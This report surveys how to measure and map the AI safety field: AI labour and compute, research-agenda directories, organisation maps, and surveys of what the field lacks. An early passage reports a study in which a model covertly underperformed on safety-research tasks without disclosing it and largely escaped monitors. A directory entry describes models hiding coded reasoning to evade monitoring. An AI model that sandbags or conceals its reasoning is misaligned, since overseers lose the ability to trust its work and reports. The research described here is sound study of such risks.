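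For example, a safety team of 100 people might lead 74% of its work while AI leads the rest. If the people got as much done as before, the team's output would equal that of about 135 people (100/0.74). The headcount would be 100 in both February and August, even though output had risen by about a third. The real effect could be larger or smaller because Anthropic's estimate covers all its research and development, not just safety, and because supervising AI takes time that people would otherwise spend on their own work.

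Companies expect AI systems to do safety research too. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its projects. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic states in its safety policy that it expects AI systems to do much of the work behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that systems capable of deception could compromise the results.

AI labour may also be worth less in safety research than in other work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) tested the company's GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse. If AI adds the equivalent of 35 people to a capabilities team of 100, a proportional drop would mean it adds only about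 22 to a safety team of the same size.

That calculation combines figures from two companies, so it only shows how large the difference could be. The gap also depends on the model, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially none. In GPT-6 Astra, the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the problem. A record of how many hours AI systems spent on safety would not have shown it either, because the model kept working but did the work less well, so anyone counting AI labour would have to measure results.

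### Computing power

Safety teams also need computing power to train and test models. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, one of his complaints was that the team didn't have enough. A headcount would have shown a well-staffed team, but not that it lacked the computing power for all the experiments it wanted to run.

Some safety work now consists mostly of computation. OpenAI has a powerful reasoning model check the full history of every standard coding agent it uses internally for actions that break company rules or go against the user's wishes. As the company uses more agents, the cost of this monitoring rises even if the safety team hires nobody. The counts of people, grants and papers don't include this work.

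Outside researchers usually have far less. The access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic typically give them up to $1,000 in credits for running the companies' models. That can pay for a modest set of tests, but not for training a large model. Researchers can avoid some of the cost by using downloadable models from companies such as Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, though they still need their own chips to run them.

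In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year if spread evenly, and only six of the funders in Manifund's digest expect to give at least that much in 2026. Manifund mentions the commitment but leaves it out of its table of funders.

The dollar value depends on the price Nvidia puts on its own chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, $50 million would keep about 2,300 chips running all year, and at $5 an hour, half as many. Chip-hours and chip type would therefore be more useful on a map than the dollar figure.

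The commitment also isn't equivalent to a cash grant of the same size, because computing power can't be used to pay salaries. Divided among the UK AI Security Institute's 50 technical staff in the 2025 headcount, it would come to $1 million each per year. British universities and other groups will presumably share it, but they will need salary funding from elsewhere before they can use it all.

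## Lists of research agendas and organisations

Directories of research agendas and organisations show some of what people in an area are trying to do, while headcounts and grant totals show only its size. The most detailed directory for technical work is the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which has come out every year since 2023. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the latest edition, for 2025, with funding from Coefficient Giving. It lists 74 research agendas, plus six entries for AI companies, one of which covers the whole of China.

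In the introduction to the 2023 edition, Gavin argued that nobody can improve how the field divides its resources without knowing the current division. Most existing overviews were too old to help, and the field had no shared record of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed.

### How the team finds and groups agendas

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes the process for the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, links listed in newsletters, and a year of Twitter posts, for a total of more than 3,000 links. They used a language model to filter out irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each of the rest, but it made systematic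 omissions, so they went through the filtered list by hand. The final version includes about 800 links.

Papers belong to the same agenda if they share a method, an aim or a group of collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's research on the circuits inside models. Others have no leader, and the people working on them may not see themselves as a group. A person or paper can appear under several agendas. The team asked AI to build categories from the papers, but the results were poor, so they adapted the previous year's list themselves.

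They asked ten friends in the field to read the whole draft, about 80 pages, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. They also contacted people behind most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year. They call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

The review leaves out policy, misuse and private research. The team also expects to miss ideas too early to turn into a paper, which may be the agendas with the fewest people working on them.

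Someone from the company AE Studio commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the company's entry linked to three real outputs but gave them invented titles, and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made the errors. Newcomers can check for such errors by opening an entry's links before relying on it.

### What an entry contains

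Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The entry on steganography evaluations is one of the shorter ones in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The table paraphrases all of it and adds the target case from the online table.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Test whether models can hide information or coded reasoning in their outputs to evade monitoring |
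| Theory of change | A model that can do this could conceal deceptive reasoning, so measuring the ability helps people judge the risk |
| Target case | Worst case |
| Problems addressed | A confined AI system escaping through hidden messages or by tricking people; a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors |
| Related agendas | Deception evaluations; monitoring of models' written reasoning |
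| Some names | Antonio Norelli, Michael Bronstein |
| Critique | Models' written reasoning is already unfaithful, so steganography is irrelevant |
| Funder | Anthropic, and through it investors such as Google and Amazon |
| Staff | 1–10 FTEs |
| Outputs | Five, on models learning to disguise their reasoning, early signs of this in leading models, traits that pass between models through hidden signals in data, text hidden in other text of equal length, and whether models use written reasoning as people do |

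The target case field records whether the work is based on average, pessimistic or worst-case assumptions about AI. The theory of change and the critique are the most useful fields for a newcomer, because headcounts and grant lists don't include anything similar.

The names are less reliable, since Norelli and Bronstein wrote only one of the five outputs and at least three of the others have different lead authors. Anyone looking for a mentor would do better to check who wrote each paper. The staff estimate is also so wide that one more person could double the effort or add only a tenth to it.

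### The largest and smallest agendas

Black-box safety means studying or controlling a model's behaviour without looking at its internal workings, and white-box safety is roughly the same as interpretability. The table adds up the outputs and staff estimates in each section of the 2025 edition. A plus sign means at least one estimate has no upper limit.

| Section | Agendas | Outputs | Sum of staff estimates (FTEs) | Agendas with no estimate |
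|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 311–915+ | 9 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 384–934 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 361–690+ | 0 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 14–73 | 1 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 40–65 | 0 |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 20–80 | 1 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 12–115 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 1,142–2,872+ | 11 |

These sums may count the same person more than once, because people can appear under several agendas. Even the lower total is almost twice the roughly 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's census, though part of the difference may be university researchers the census missed.

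Iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs through training and prompting, is the largest body of work. The written edition puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", but the online table splits it into six agendas without staff figures. Reverse engineering, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a model, has the largest estimate of any single agenda, at 100–200 FTEs. Attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing their capabilities, and building safeguards around them each have an estimate of "100+".

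The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, has three FTEs, the smallest figure given as a single number rather than a range. Research on how the brain produces social and moral instincts has 1–5 FTEs, and Steve Byrnes is the only person listed for it.

Theory accounts for 8% of the outputs but only 1–3% of the estimated staff, partly because agent foundations has no staff estimate and partly because a forum post counts as much as a long experimental paper. The staff estimates are a better starting point for a newcomer who wants to know how crowded theory is.

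### What changed between editions

The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team searched harder each time and the field also grew, so the increase in links can't be used to measure the field's growth.

In 2023 the main categories were understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. For 2025 the team replaced the first two with black-box and white-box safety, and gave evaluations and multi-agent work their own sections. They also defined agendas more by type of solution and less by the people leading them.

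The 2023 edition listed funding amounts where possible, such as $145,000 for the interpretability group Timaeus. The 2025 edition names funders but not the amounts, so it is less useful for comparing budgets.

Staff estimates are too rough to show trends. AI control was estimated at about 10 FTEs in 2023 and 5–50 in 2025, so it may have halved or grown fivefold. The estimate for ordinary alignment training changed from roughly 1,000 to "more than 500", probably because of a different guess about who counts, since AI companies were expanding.

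The team estimates the field grows by about 20% a year, and expects that a list this detailed will eventually be too much to compile by hand, even with help from language models. At two hours each, the 80 entries took about 160 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. If the number of entries also grew by 20% a year, the work would double in just under four years, which a small team could still manage. The search is harder to keep up, because the team examined about four links for every one they kept. They have considered updating the list continuously instead of once a year, but someone would still have to check each addition because of the risk of invented titles.

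### Another way to divide technical research

Delaney and colleagues sorted AI companies' papers mainly by purpose, while the Shallow Review separates its two largest sections by whether researchers look inside the model.

Delaney and colleagues made unlearning a separate category, beside interpretability. The Shallow Review puts it under black-box safety, although its entry describes a mixture of methods and labels eight of the 18 outputs "mostly white-box". Moving unlearning to white-box safety would make that the larger of the two sections, with 220 outputs to 204 instead of 202 to 222. Comparing individual agendas is therefore a more reliable way to judge what the field neglects than comparing sections.

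The better scheme depends on the purpose. A separate category makes it easy to see that companies published little on unlearning. The Shallow Review's entry is more useful to someone who wants to work on unlearning, because it lists the main approaches and the researchers using them.

Other lists set out what researchers think the field should prioritise. *The Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) came out of an international meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 to encourage investment in safety research. Contributors came from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others. That breadth is helpful because the Shallow Review's entry for Chinese companies has no outputs. But a list of priorities doesn't show how many people are working on each topic.

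### The AISafety.com map

To find an employer or a course, a newcomer needs a list of organisations. Robertson (2025), in *Map of AI Safety v2*, introduced the current version of the best-known one, the map on AISafety.com. It has 16 categories:

- **Research and policy:** conceptual research, empirical research, capabilities research, forecasting, strategy, governance and advocacy
- **Support:** funding, research support, career support, training and education, and resources
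- **Media:** blogs, newsletters, podcasts and video

On 25 March 2026 the map had about 310 entries, each with a one- or two-sentence description. When each entry is counted only under its first category, training and education was the largest with 40, followed by empirical research with 34, funding with 33 and governance with 31. Another 47 were blogs, newsletters, podcasts or video channels. The total is therefore far higher than the number of organisations doing research or policy work, about 140. Some entries are individual researchers, and the Future of Life Institute, its fellowships and its podcast have separate entries.

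Readers can suggest corrections in a comment or through a form, and the map has a graveyard for discontinued projects. *AISafety.com*, an early post about the wider website, reports that the project relied on volunteers and that one organiser paid costs personally.

The map is fairly current. It reflects the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of direction by putting governance first among its categories. But it still described an alignment group at New York University as doing experiments, while McAleese's census lists the university's group as closing or ending its technical work in 2024.

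Directories can go out of date quickly without paid staff. AI Watch, an older database of people, organisations and agendas, was last updated in May 2023, and its maintainer has appealed for money and contributors. In March 2026 the AISafety.com map still recommended AI Watch as a reference, with no warning about its age.

### Directories of governance work

Governance has no equivalent of the Shallow Review, which puts agendas, critiques, funders and staff estimates in one place. The AISafety.com map is probably the best international list of governance organisations. It has 31 entries with governance as their first category and 14 more with it as their second or third.

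The March 2026 map omits four of the 12 governance, advocacy and forecasting groups that received the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grants in 2025: CivAI, Encode, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Oxford China Policy Lab. If these 12 are typical, the map lacks about a third of the well-funded groups, and it probably misses more of the small ones.

*Interactive AI Governance Map* introduced a separate map in March 2024, with a spreadsheet for suggested changes. One reader said the map would soon need a section for grassroots campaigns such as PauseAI.

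*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a newer project by Mapping AI, is the closest thing to a dedicated governance directory. It covers people and organisations in 12 groups, including government, think tanks, AI companies, investors, unions and the media. Unlike the AISafety.com map, it also tries to show where they stand on AI policy, by scoring each one's general stance, view of the risks and expectations of when advanced AI will arrive. The scores are weighted averages in which an organisation's own answers count for more than outsiders' observations. This should reduce misunderstandings, but it also lets organisations influence how they appear.

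The map is still an unfinished trial version, and the project is asking the public for names to add. According to Mapping AI's *About* page, the five people who run it want to use the map as the basis for a shared policy agenda, focused on who benefits from AI, before the 2028 presidential election. That aim may affect whom they include.

Directories of policy documents are more complete than directories of policy organisations. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by the risks they cover, the people and industries they apply to, and whether they are in force. Most documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Mapping* are American, so the dataset is a poor guide to other countries.

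*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 post, scores how well existing rules and voluntary commitments deal with each kind of risk, and the average is 0.64 out of 3. Economic and societal risks have almost no coverage, and the best coverage of risks from the most advanced models comes from companies' voluntary policies. The scores are one person's and open to dispute, but a few harsh marks are unlikely to explain such a low average.

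### An economist looks for a place

An economist who has advised a finance ministry for ten years and wants to work on AI safety could start with the AISafety.com map. They would first find the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose three-month fellowship for professionals moving into the field has its own entry. They might also fit in at MIT FutureTech, which studies how trends in computing affect economic growth, or at Epoch AI. Within an hour, they would have a list of places to contact, each with a short description.

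The Shallow Review includes technical options that an economist might not expect. "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" uses game theory to predict how AI systems will behave towards one another. The entry lists 10 FTEs, 12 outputs and four funders, including the Cooperative AI Foundation. A neighbouring agenda, which builds tools for testing groups of AI systems, has 10–15 FTEs. Adding the two FTE figures would be a mistake because seven of the nine people named under tools also appear under theory.

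For work in American policy, Mapping AI could show which unions, think tanks and officials are interested in AI's economic effects, and where they disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* describes government departments' legal powers, budgets and AI programmes. This would help someone with ministry experience see which offices have the authority to act.

The low scores for economic risks in *Most AI governance doesn't govern* measure rules, not how many people work on those risks, so they don't show whether the field needs another economist. Dozens of economists could be writing proposals that no government has adopted, in which case the problem would be a lack of political support. Or hardly anyone may be working on these risks. An economist can't tell from these directories which is true.

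| The economist's question | What the directories offer |
|---|---|
| Who works on this? | A good starting list, with gaps among policy groups |
| What do they do? | A sentence or two on each organisation; much more on technical agendas |
| How many people are there? | Wide ranges for most technical agendas; nothing for governance |
| How much money do they have? | Names of funders for many technical agendas, but few amounts |
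| Which risks do existing rules cover? | A fairly detailed answer, mainly for the United States |
| Would another economist help? | No answer |

McAleese's census estimates that the Centre for the Governance of AI has 40 full-time-equivalent staff, but it doesn't include how many are economists or whether the centre has a project that needs one. The quickest way to find out is to ask a few organisations what they would do with another economist that they can't do now. Naming a specific project would be a much better sign of need than general enthusiasm.

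### Matching organisations to threats

The economist might also want to start from a danger, such as mass unemployment or loss of control, and see who is trying to prevent it. In a post that received no replies, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone had systematically matched AI safety organisations to the failures they address, such as misalignment, misuse and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems. The writer suggested combining an existing catalogue of risks with an existing list of organisations to find gaps.

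Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) does part of the work for technical research by counting how many agendas could help with each of a set of alignment problems. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction or shutdown. Two of those six are small, one with about five full-time equivalents (FTEs) and the other with 5–10.

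These figures count agendas, so they don't show how much work goes into each problem. The labels are the team's best guesses about which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from one school of thought about alignment, so the list doesn't include mass unemployment.

A more useful table would divide each organisation's staff among threats. The next table does this for three hypothetical organisations.

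| Organisation | Loss of control | Misuse | Economic disruption | General research | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Interpretability laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy institute | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 5 | 20 | 60 |

If the table had only a tick for each threat an organisation works on, loss of control and misuse would have two ticks each and economic disruption would have one. Economic disruption would seem to get half as much attention as either of the others, but it has less than a third as many staff as either.

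The column for general research matters just as much, because interpretability might help people detect deception, find dangerous knowledge or fix faulty products. Counting the laboratory's 20 people under loss of control would raise that total from 18 to 38. Leaving them out would make the threat look more neglected than it is. Listing them separately lets readers decide how much their work helps.

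Whoever built the table would first need to define threats that don't overlap, or state a rule for work that addresses two at once. Each figure would also need a date, a source and a note of whether the organisation had confirmed it. Confirmation matters because public descriptions are often too vague to divide staff by threat, and organisations have a reason to claim they work on whichever threat donors currently favour.

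The job is fairly small. The AISafety.com map lists about 140 research and policy organisations, and the Shallow Review's team spends two hours on each of its own entries. At that rate, covering them all would take about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person. Waiting for the organisations to reply would probably take longer.

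## Surveys of what the field lacks

Three studies report what people in the field think it lacks, which a directory of organisations can't show. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, asked employers and funders what staff and skills they lacked. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked technical researchers which topics deserved more money. BlueDot asked policy groups and campaigners what was missing from AI safety advocacy. Coefficient Giving has also published calls for people to found organisations it thinks are missing.

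### Senior people who can supervise

John Teichman of MATS conducted all 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, safety organisations, foundations and government bodies, which MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance draw on fewer of them. Teichman reports impressions and doesn't count answers, so a reader can't tell how many people made a given point.

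The main finding is a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. An organisation with three of them, each able to supervise three juniors properly, can employ only nine juniors, however much money it has and however many people apply. Organisations in this position hire only people who need little guidance. They have little room for hiring mistakes, so they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A few large organisations instead had spare supervisors but no approval for new posts.

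AI tools seem to be making the shortage worse. Juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice, and leave someone else to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. When Teichman spoke to them, they mostly wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up, so these forecasts are a weak basis for choosing a career.

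MATS Research proposes six remedies:

- longer evaluation periods, because three months is often too short to show who can work independently
- four-week work trials, which would screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research
- a standard assessment of each fellow by their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence
- practice in large shared codebases like those at AI companies
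- placements in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies for people entering governance
- broader teaching on forecasting, the economics of computing power and which threats are plausible

These would help employers choose people and help candidates prepare, but none would quickly produce another supervisor. The organisation in the example would still have nine places, though it might fill them with better candidates. Training research managers could help sooner, since a good manager does not need to be an outstanding researcher.

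Employers also have a reason to overstate the field's need for trained senior staff. An organisation that trains a junior pays the whole cost and may then lose that person to another employer, so each would prefer to hire someone already trained, even if the field would gain from more training. MATS benefits from the finding that fellowships are important for hiring, but it mainly produces junior researchers. The report's central finding, that junior researchers aren't what is scarce, is more believable because it goes against MATS's interests.

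### Where fellowship graduates go

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but it is unclear how many of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to graduate in 2026 will find work in the field. Figures from programmes other than MATS are scattered and less reliable than MATS's own, but they suggest about 80%, close to the share MATS reports for its fellows.

The 80% figure seems too high to apply to all graduates. If 80% of the 2026 graduates stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, but McAleese's census found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. If the field grew by 25% a year, it would have room for about 275 more people, or 11–14% of the graduates.

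The gap is smaller than it looks, because one person may attend several fellowships, many graduates return to universities that the census mostly misses, and funding is growing unusually fast. Some graduates must still be leaving the field. MATS is not representative of other programs because it is so well known, and people who take a short or remote course give up less to attend and may be less committed.

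Programmes could measure how many people they add to the field by recording what each graduate is doing one and two years later, and by including people who don't reply in the total. They would also need to follow some applicants they narrowly rejected. If 75% of those applicants found work in AI safety anyway, a programme with an 80% success rate would have added very few people.

There is even less information on governance. About 15 to 20 governance fellowships produce perhaps several hundred graduates a year, but the fullest public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn this mostly by working in government. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or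 living in Washington or Brussels, so a well-qualified person in one capital may be unable to take a job in another.

Research fellowships also rarely train operations staff, who handle hiring, finance and contracts. Vacancies for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. Senior posts such as head of operations seem to be the hardest to fill. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for.

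### Which technical research experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues, three of whom worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided technical research into 105 topics. They chose example papers for each topic and invited 515 researchers, starting with the papers' first authors. Of those invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

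Participants chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each topic from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the topic's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and dropped 29 topics that had fewer than three ratings on either statement.

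| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
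| 5 | Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of groups of AI systems | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |

Theory of how deep learning works ranked near the bottom. It includes research on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as the model grows. The survey listed the subjects of agent foundations, such as decision theory, separately.

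The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. The survey's list of the 15 most promising topics is also meant to include only those that average at least 4 on both questions, but two average less than 4 on tractability. The high score for finding hidden abilities is more reliable, because 16 people rated it. The general preference for testing and monitoring, which account for nine of the top 15 topics, is also more reliable.

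O'Brien and colleagues recruited people through their papers and asked them to rate the subjects they knew, so many probably rated their own field. Because the survey was anonymous, this can't be checked. If everyone favoured their own field equally, the ranking would hardly change, because all the scores would rise together. But the ranking would be wrong if some fields attract more enthusiastic people than others. Theorists, for example, may be quicker to admit that their work won't prevent a disaster within a few years. Since many participants were probably rating their own field, it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one topic both important and tractable.

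The $10 million figure in the tractability statement also affects the results. Limiting who can access a model and through which interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Other security topics, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), show a similar gap. Work on these topics may need years of engineering and much more than $10 million. Coefficient Giving has since made a single AI safety grant 16 times that size, so a low tractability score is a weaker reason for a large funder to avoid a topic than it was when the survey ran.

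### Comparing the ranking with the headcounts

The survey had no question about how many people already worked on each topic. The table lists one topic from each of five areas, alongside estimates of staff numbers from McAleese's census and the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

| Area | Topic in the survey | Promise | FTEs in the census | FTEs in the Shallow Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 20.22 | 100 | 361–690+ |
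| Multi-agent work | Measuring and testing groups of AI systems | 18.35 | 11 | 40–65 |
| Interpretability | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 122 | 384–934 |
| AI control | Controlling untrusted models | 17.00 | 11 | 5–50 |
| AI security | Running models in isolated, confidential computing | 15.68 | 21 | no figure |

Multi-agent work and AI control look the most neglected. Both have topics that score about as well as the interpretability topic, but in the census each has an eleventh as many people as interpretability. Promise scores can't be used directly in the a/n formula, because a score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much good as a score of 10. But under that formula, one more person would do more good in interpretability than in multi-agent work only if interpretability were more than 11 times as valuable an area. On the Shallow Review's estimates, the threshold is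 between 6 and 23 times.

Funding has changed since the survey. Redwood Research's new two-year funding for AI control is at least seven times the amount in the tractability statement. Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million for multi-agent research. Either area could now have money but lack people to spend it well, so newcomers would do best to ask groups working there whether they have supervisors.

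It is harder to judge whether evaluations are short of people, because they have the highest scores and a fairly large staff. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous abilities still receive too little money for their importance. A large area can be short of people if the need is large enough, but a survey with no mention of current staffing gives only indirect evidence of a shortage.

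### Advocacy in Britain and elsewhere

The technical survey deliberately excluded governance, including advocacy. BlueDot's study partly covers these areas, based on conversations with about 30 people at think tanks, policy research groups and grassroots campaigns, mainly in the UK. It describes the situation in June 2025 and defines advocacy as any attempt to influence political, economic or social institutions, including public education and policy recommendations.

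Almost every organisation wanted more advocacy aimed at the public. In polls, most British people said they were concerned about AI and supported regulating it, but far fewer considered it a priority, so politicians had little reason to act. Several interviewees also wanted a more hopeful message, because warnings of extinction can make people feel helpless. They suggested presenting safety as a way to gain the benefits of AI, and using concrete examples instead of terms such as "catastrophic risks".

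Interviewees disagreed about what to ask the public to support. The British government was then planning an AI bill for 2026. Some saw this as a rare opportunity, while others feared that campaigners would use up their influence on a weak law or endanger the UK AI Security Institute's access to companies' models. Most agreed that it would help if voters cared more about AI risk, even without a specific law to support.

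BlueDot also found poor coordination among advocacy groups. Groups learned about one another's work through chats and occasional meetings, and one might pay for a poll without knowing that another had already run it. Some made incompatible demands, which gave the government an excuse to do nothing. BlueDot concludes that advocacy definitely has room for more people. But more organisations with different demands could make the problem of incompatible demands worse, so some of the new people might do more good by coordinating the existing groups.

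These interviewees work on policy and campaigns, so it is unsurprising that they want more of that work. Outside evidence partly supports their view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. McAleese's census implies about 7.6 technical researchers per advocate worldwide, or five after adding the two large American advocacy groups it missed. Neither ratio shows how many advocates the field should have. The same essay points out that companies had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did in 2023, which is better evidence that advocates are outnumbered where decisions are made.

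*AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* gives what it calls a quick estimate that implementation, such as drafting laws and explaining them to politicians, receives less than 10% as much money as research. The figure depends heavily on the funder, since about two-thirds of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger AI grants of 2025 went to governance, advocacy and forecasting. However, much of that paid for policy research, which the estimate counts as research.

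### Founders for missing organisations

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* argued that most of the activities that would help with advanced AI have no significant project behind them. The funder rarely received promising applications for this work. Its examples were:

- policy work in important countries that the field has neglected
- better model specifications, which set out how an AI model should behave
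- security software, including tools to detect and block the theft of model weights
- ways to detect dangerous AI behaviour in real use
- means for companies and countries to defuse a crisis
- systems for reporting and tracking AI incidents
- technology for checking that countries keep to AI treaties

When Coefficient Giving creates such an organisation itself, it reshapes the plan to suit the founder it has recruited.

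Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, is a public version of the same search. It uses scouts to find founders and pays for successful referrals, and a later update from Coefficient Giving describes it as still open. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, but people have only recently begun to build equivalents for AI.

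Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists projects that at least one grantmaker has endorsed and wants to fund. This makes it more useful to a founder than an ordinary list of research priorities. It is less useful for identifying neglected work, because Coefficient Giving says the list is far from complete and that other people may already be working on the projects, including teams it would like to expand.

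Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant for founders: $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9–18 months, $2–20 million to launch an organisation, and $20–200 million, sometimes more, to expand one. The funder recommends that founders first talk to people already working on the problem, and accepts that a new team inside an existing organisation may be better than a new organisation. This advice is a useful check on a list that reflects one funder's theory of what would help.

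Independent evidence of a shortage of founders is scarce. No incubator for AI safety organisations seems to have reported that it can't find enough good candidates. A funder that wants to spend over $1 billion a year will find too few founders, even if smaller donors would find enough. An incubator could help test for a shortage by publishing how many applicants it judged good enough and how many of those it turned away for lack of money or places.

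### Researchers, managers, policy staff or founders?

The employers and Coefficient Giving agree that experienced people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own main limit is staff time. Connections between the sources make their agreement weaker evidence. MATS interviewed some funders, and Coefficient Giving supports both MATS and BlueDot.

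In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, five of the 31 participants who favoured research on anticipating dangerous abilities said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. They may have been describing the shortage of experienced engineers, who are easier to find at a higher salary. Coefficient Giving now tells founders to budget for competitive pay, so money may be less of an obstacle than it was in early 2025.

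The sources conflict more seriously over what experienced people should do. The leader of a safety team at an AI company could supervise junior researchers, found an organisation or help give away money. Coefficient Giving thinks many people in such jobs would do more good by starting their own projects, while *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that its next grantmakers will be among the most influential people in the field. Any move that fills one of these gaps also creates another. If a researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start an organisation with nine junior staff, the old team needs a new supervisor and the new organisation needs at least two besides the founder.

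The technical survey and MATS's interviews also differ in time horizon. The survey favoured topics where $10 million would bring measurable progress in two years, which suits evaluations. MATS's interviewees expected a growing need for people who invent new lines of research, few of which would produce much in two years. A funder could reasonably use the survey to guide its short grants and the interviews to guide its fellowships.

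Most of these appeals are for people with more experience than a recent graduate has. A graduate may therefore gain more at first from a job with a good supervisor than from one in the most neglected area. Experienced managers, civil servants and security engineers are closer to what the sources list as missing, and may need only a few months to learn about AI safety.

None of the surveys made people choose between needs. A better survey would ask every participant how they would divide 20 experienced people among supervision, grantmaking, policy, security and new organisations. It would also record each participant's job, so readers could see how many assigned all 20 to their own field.
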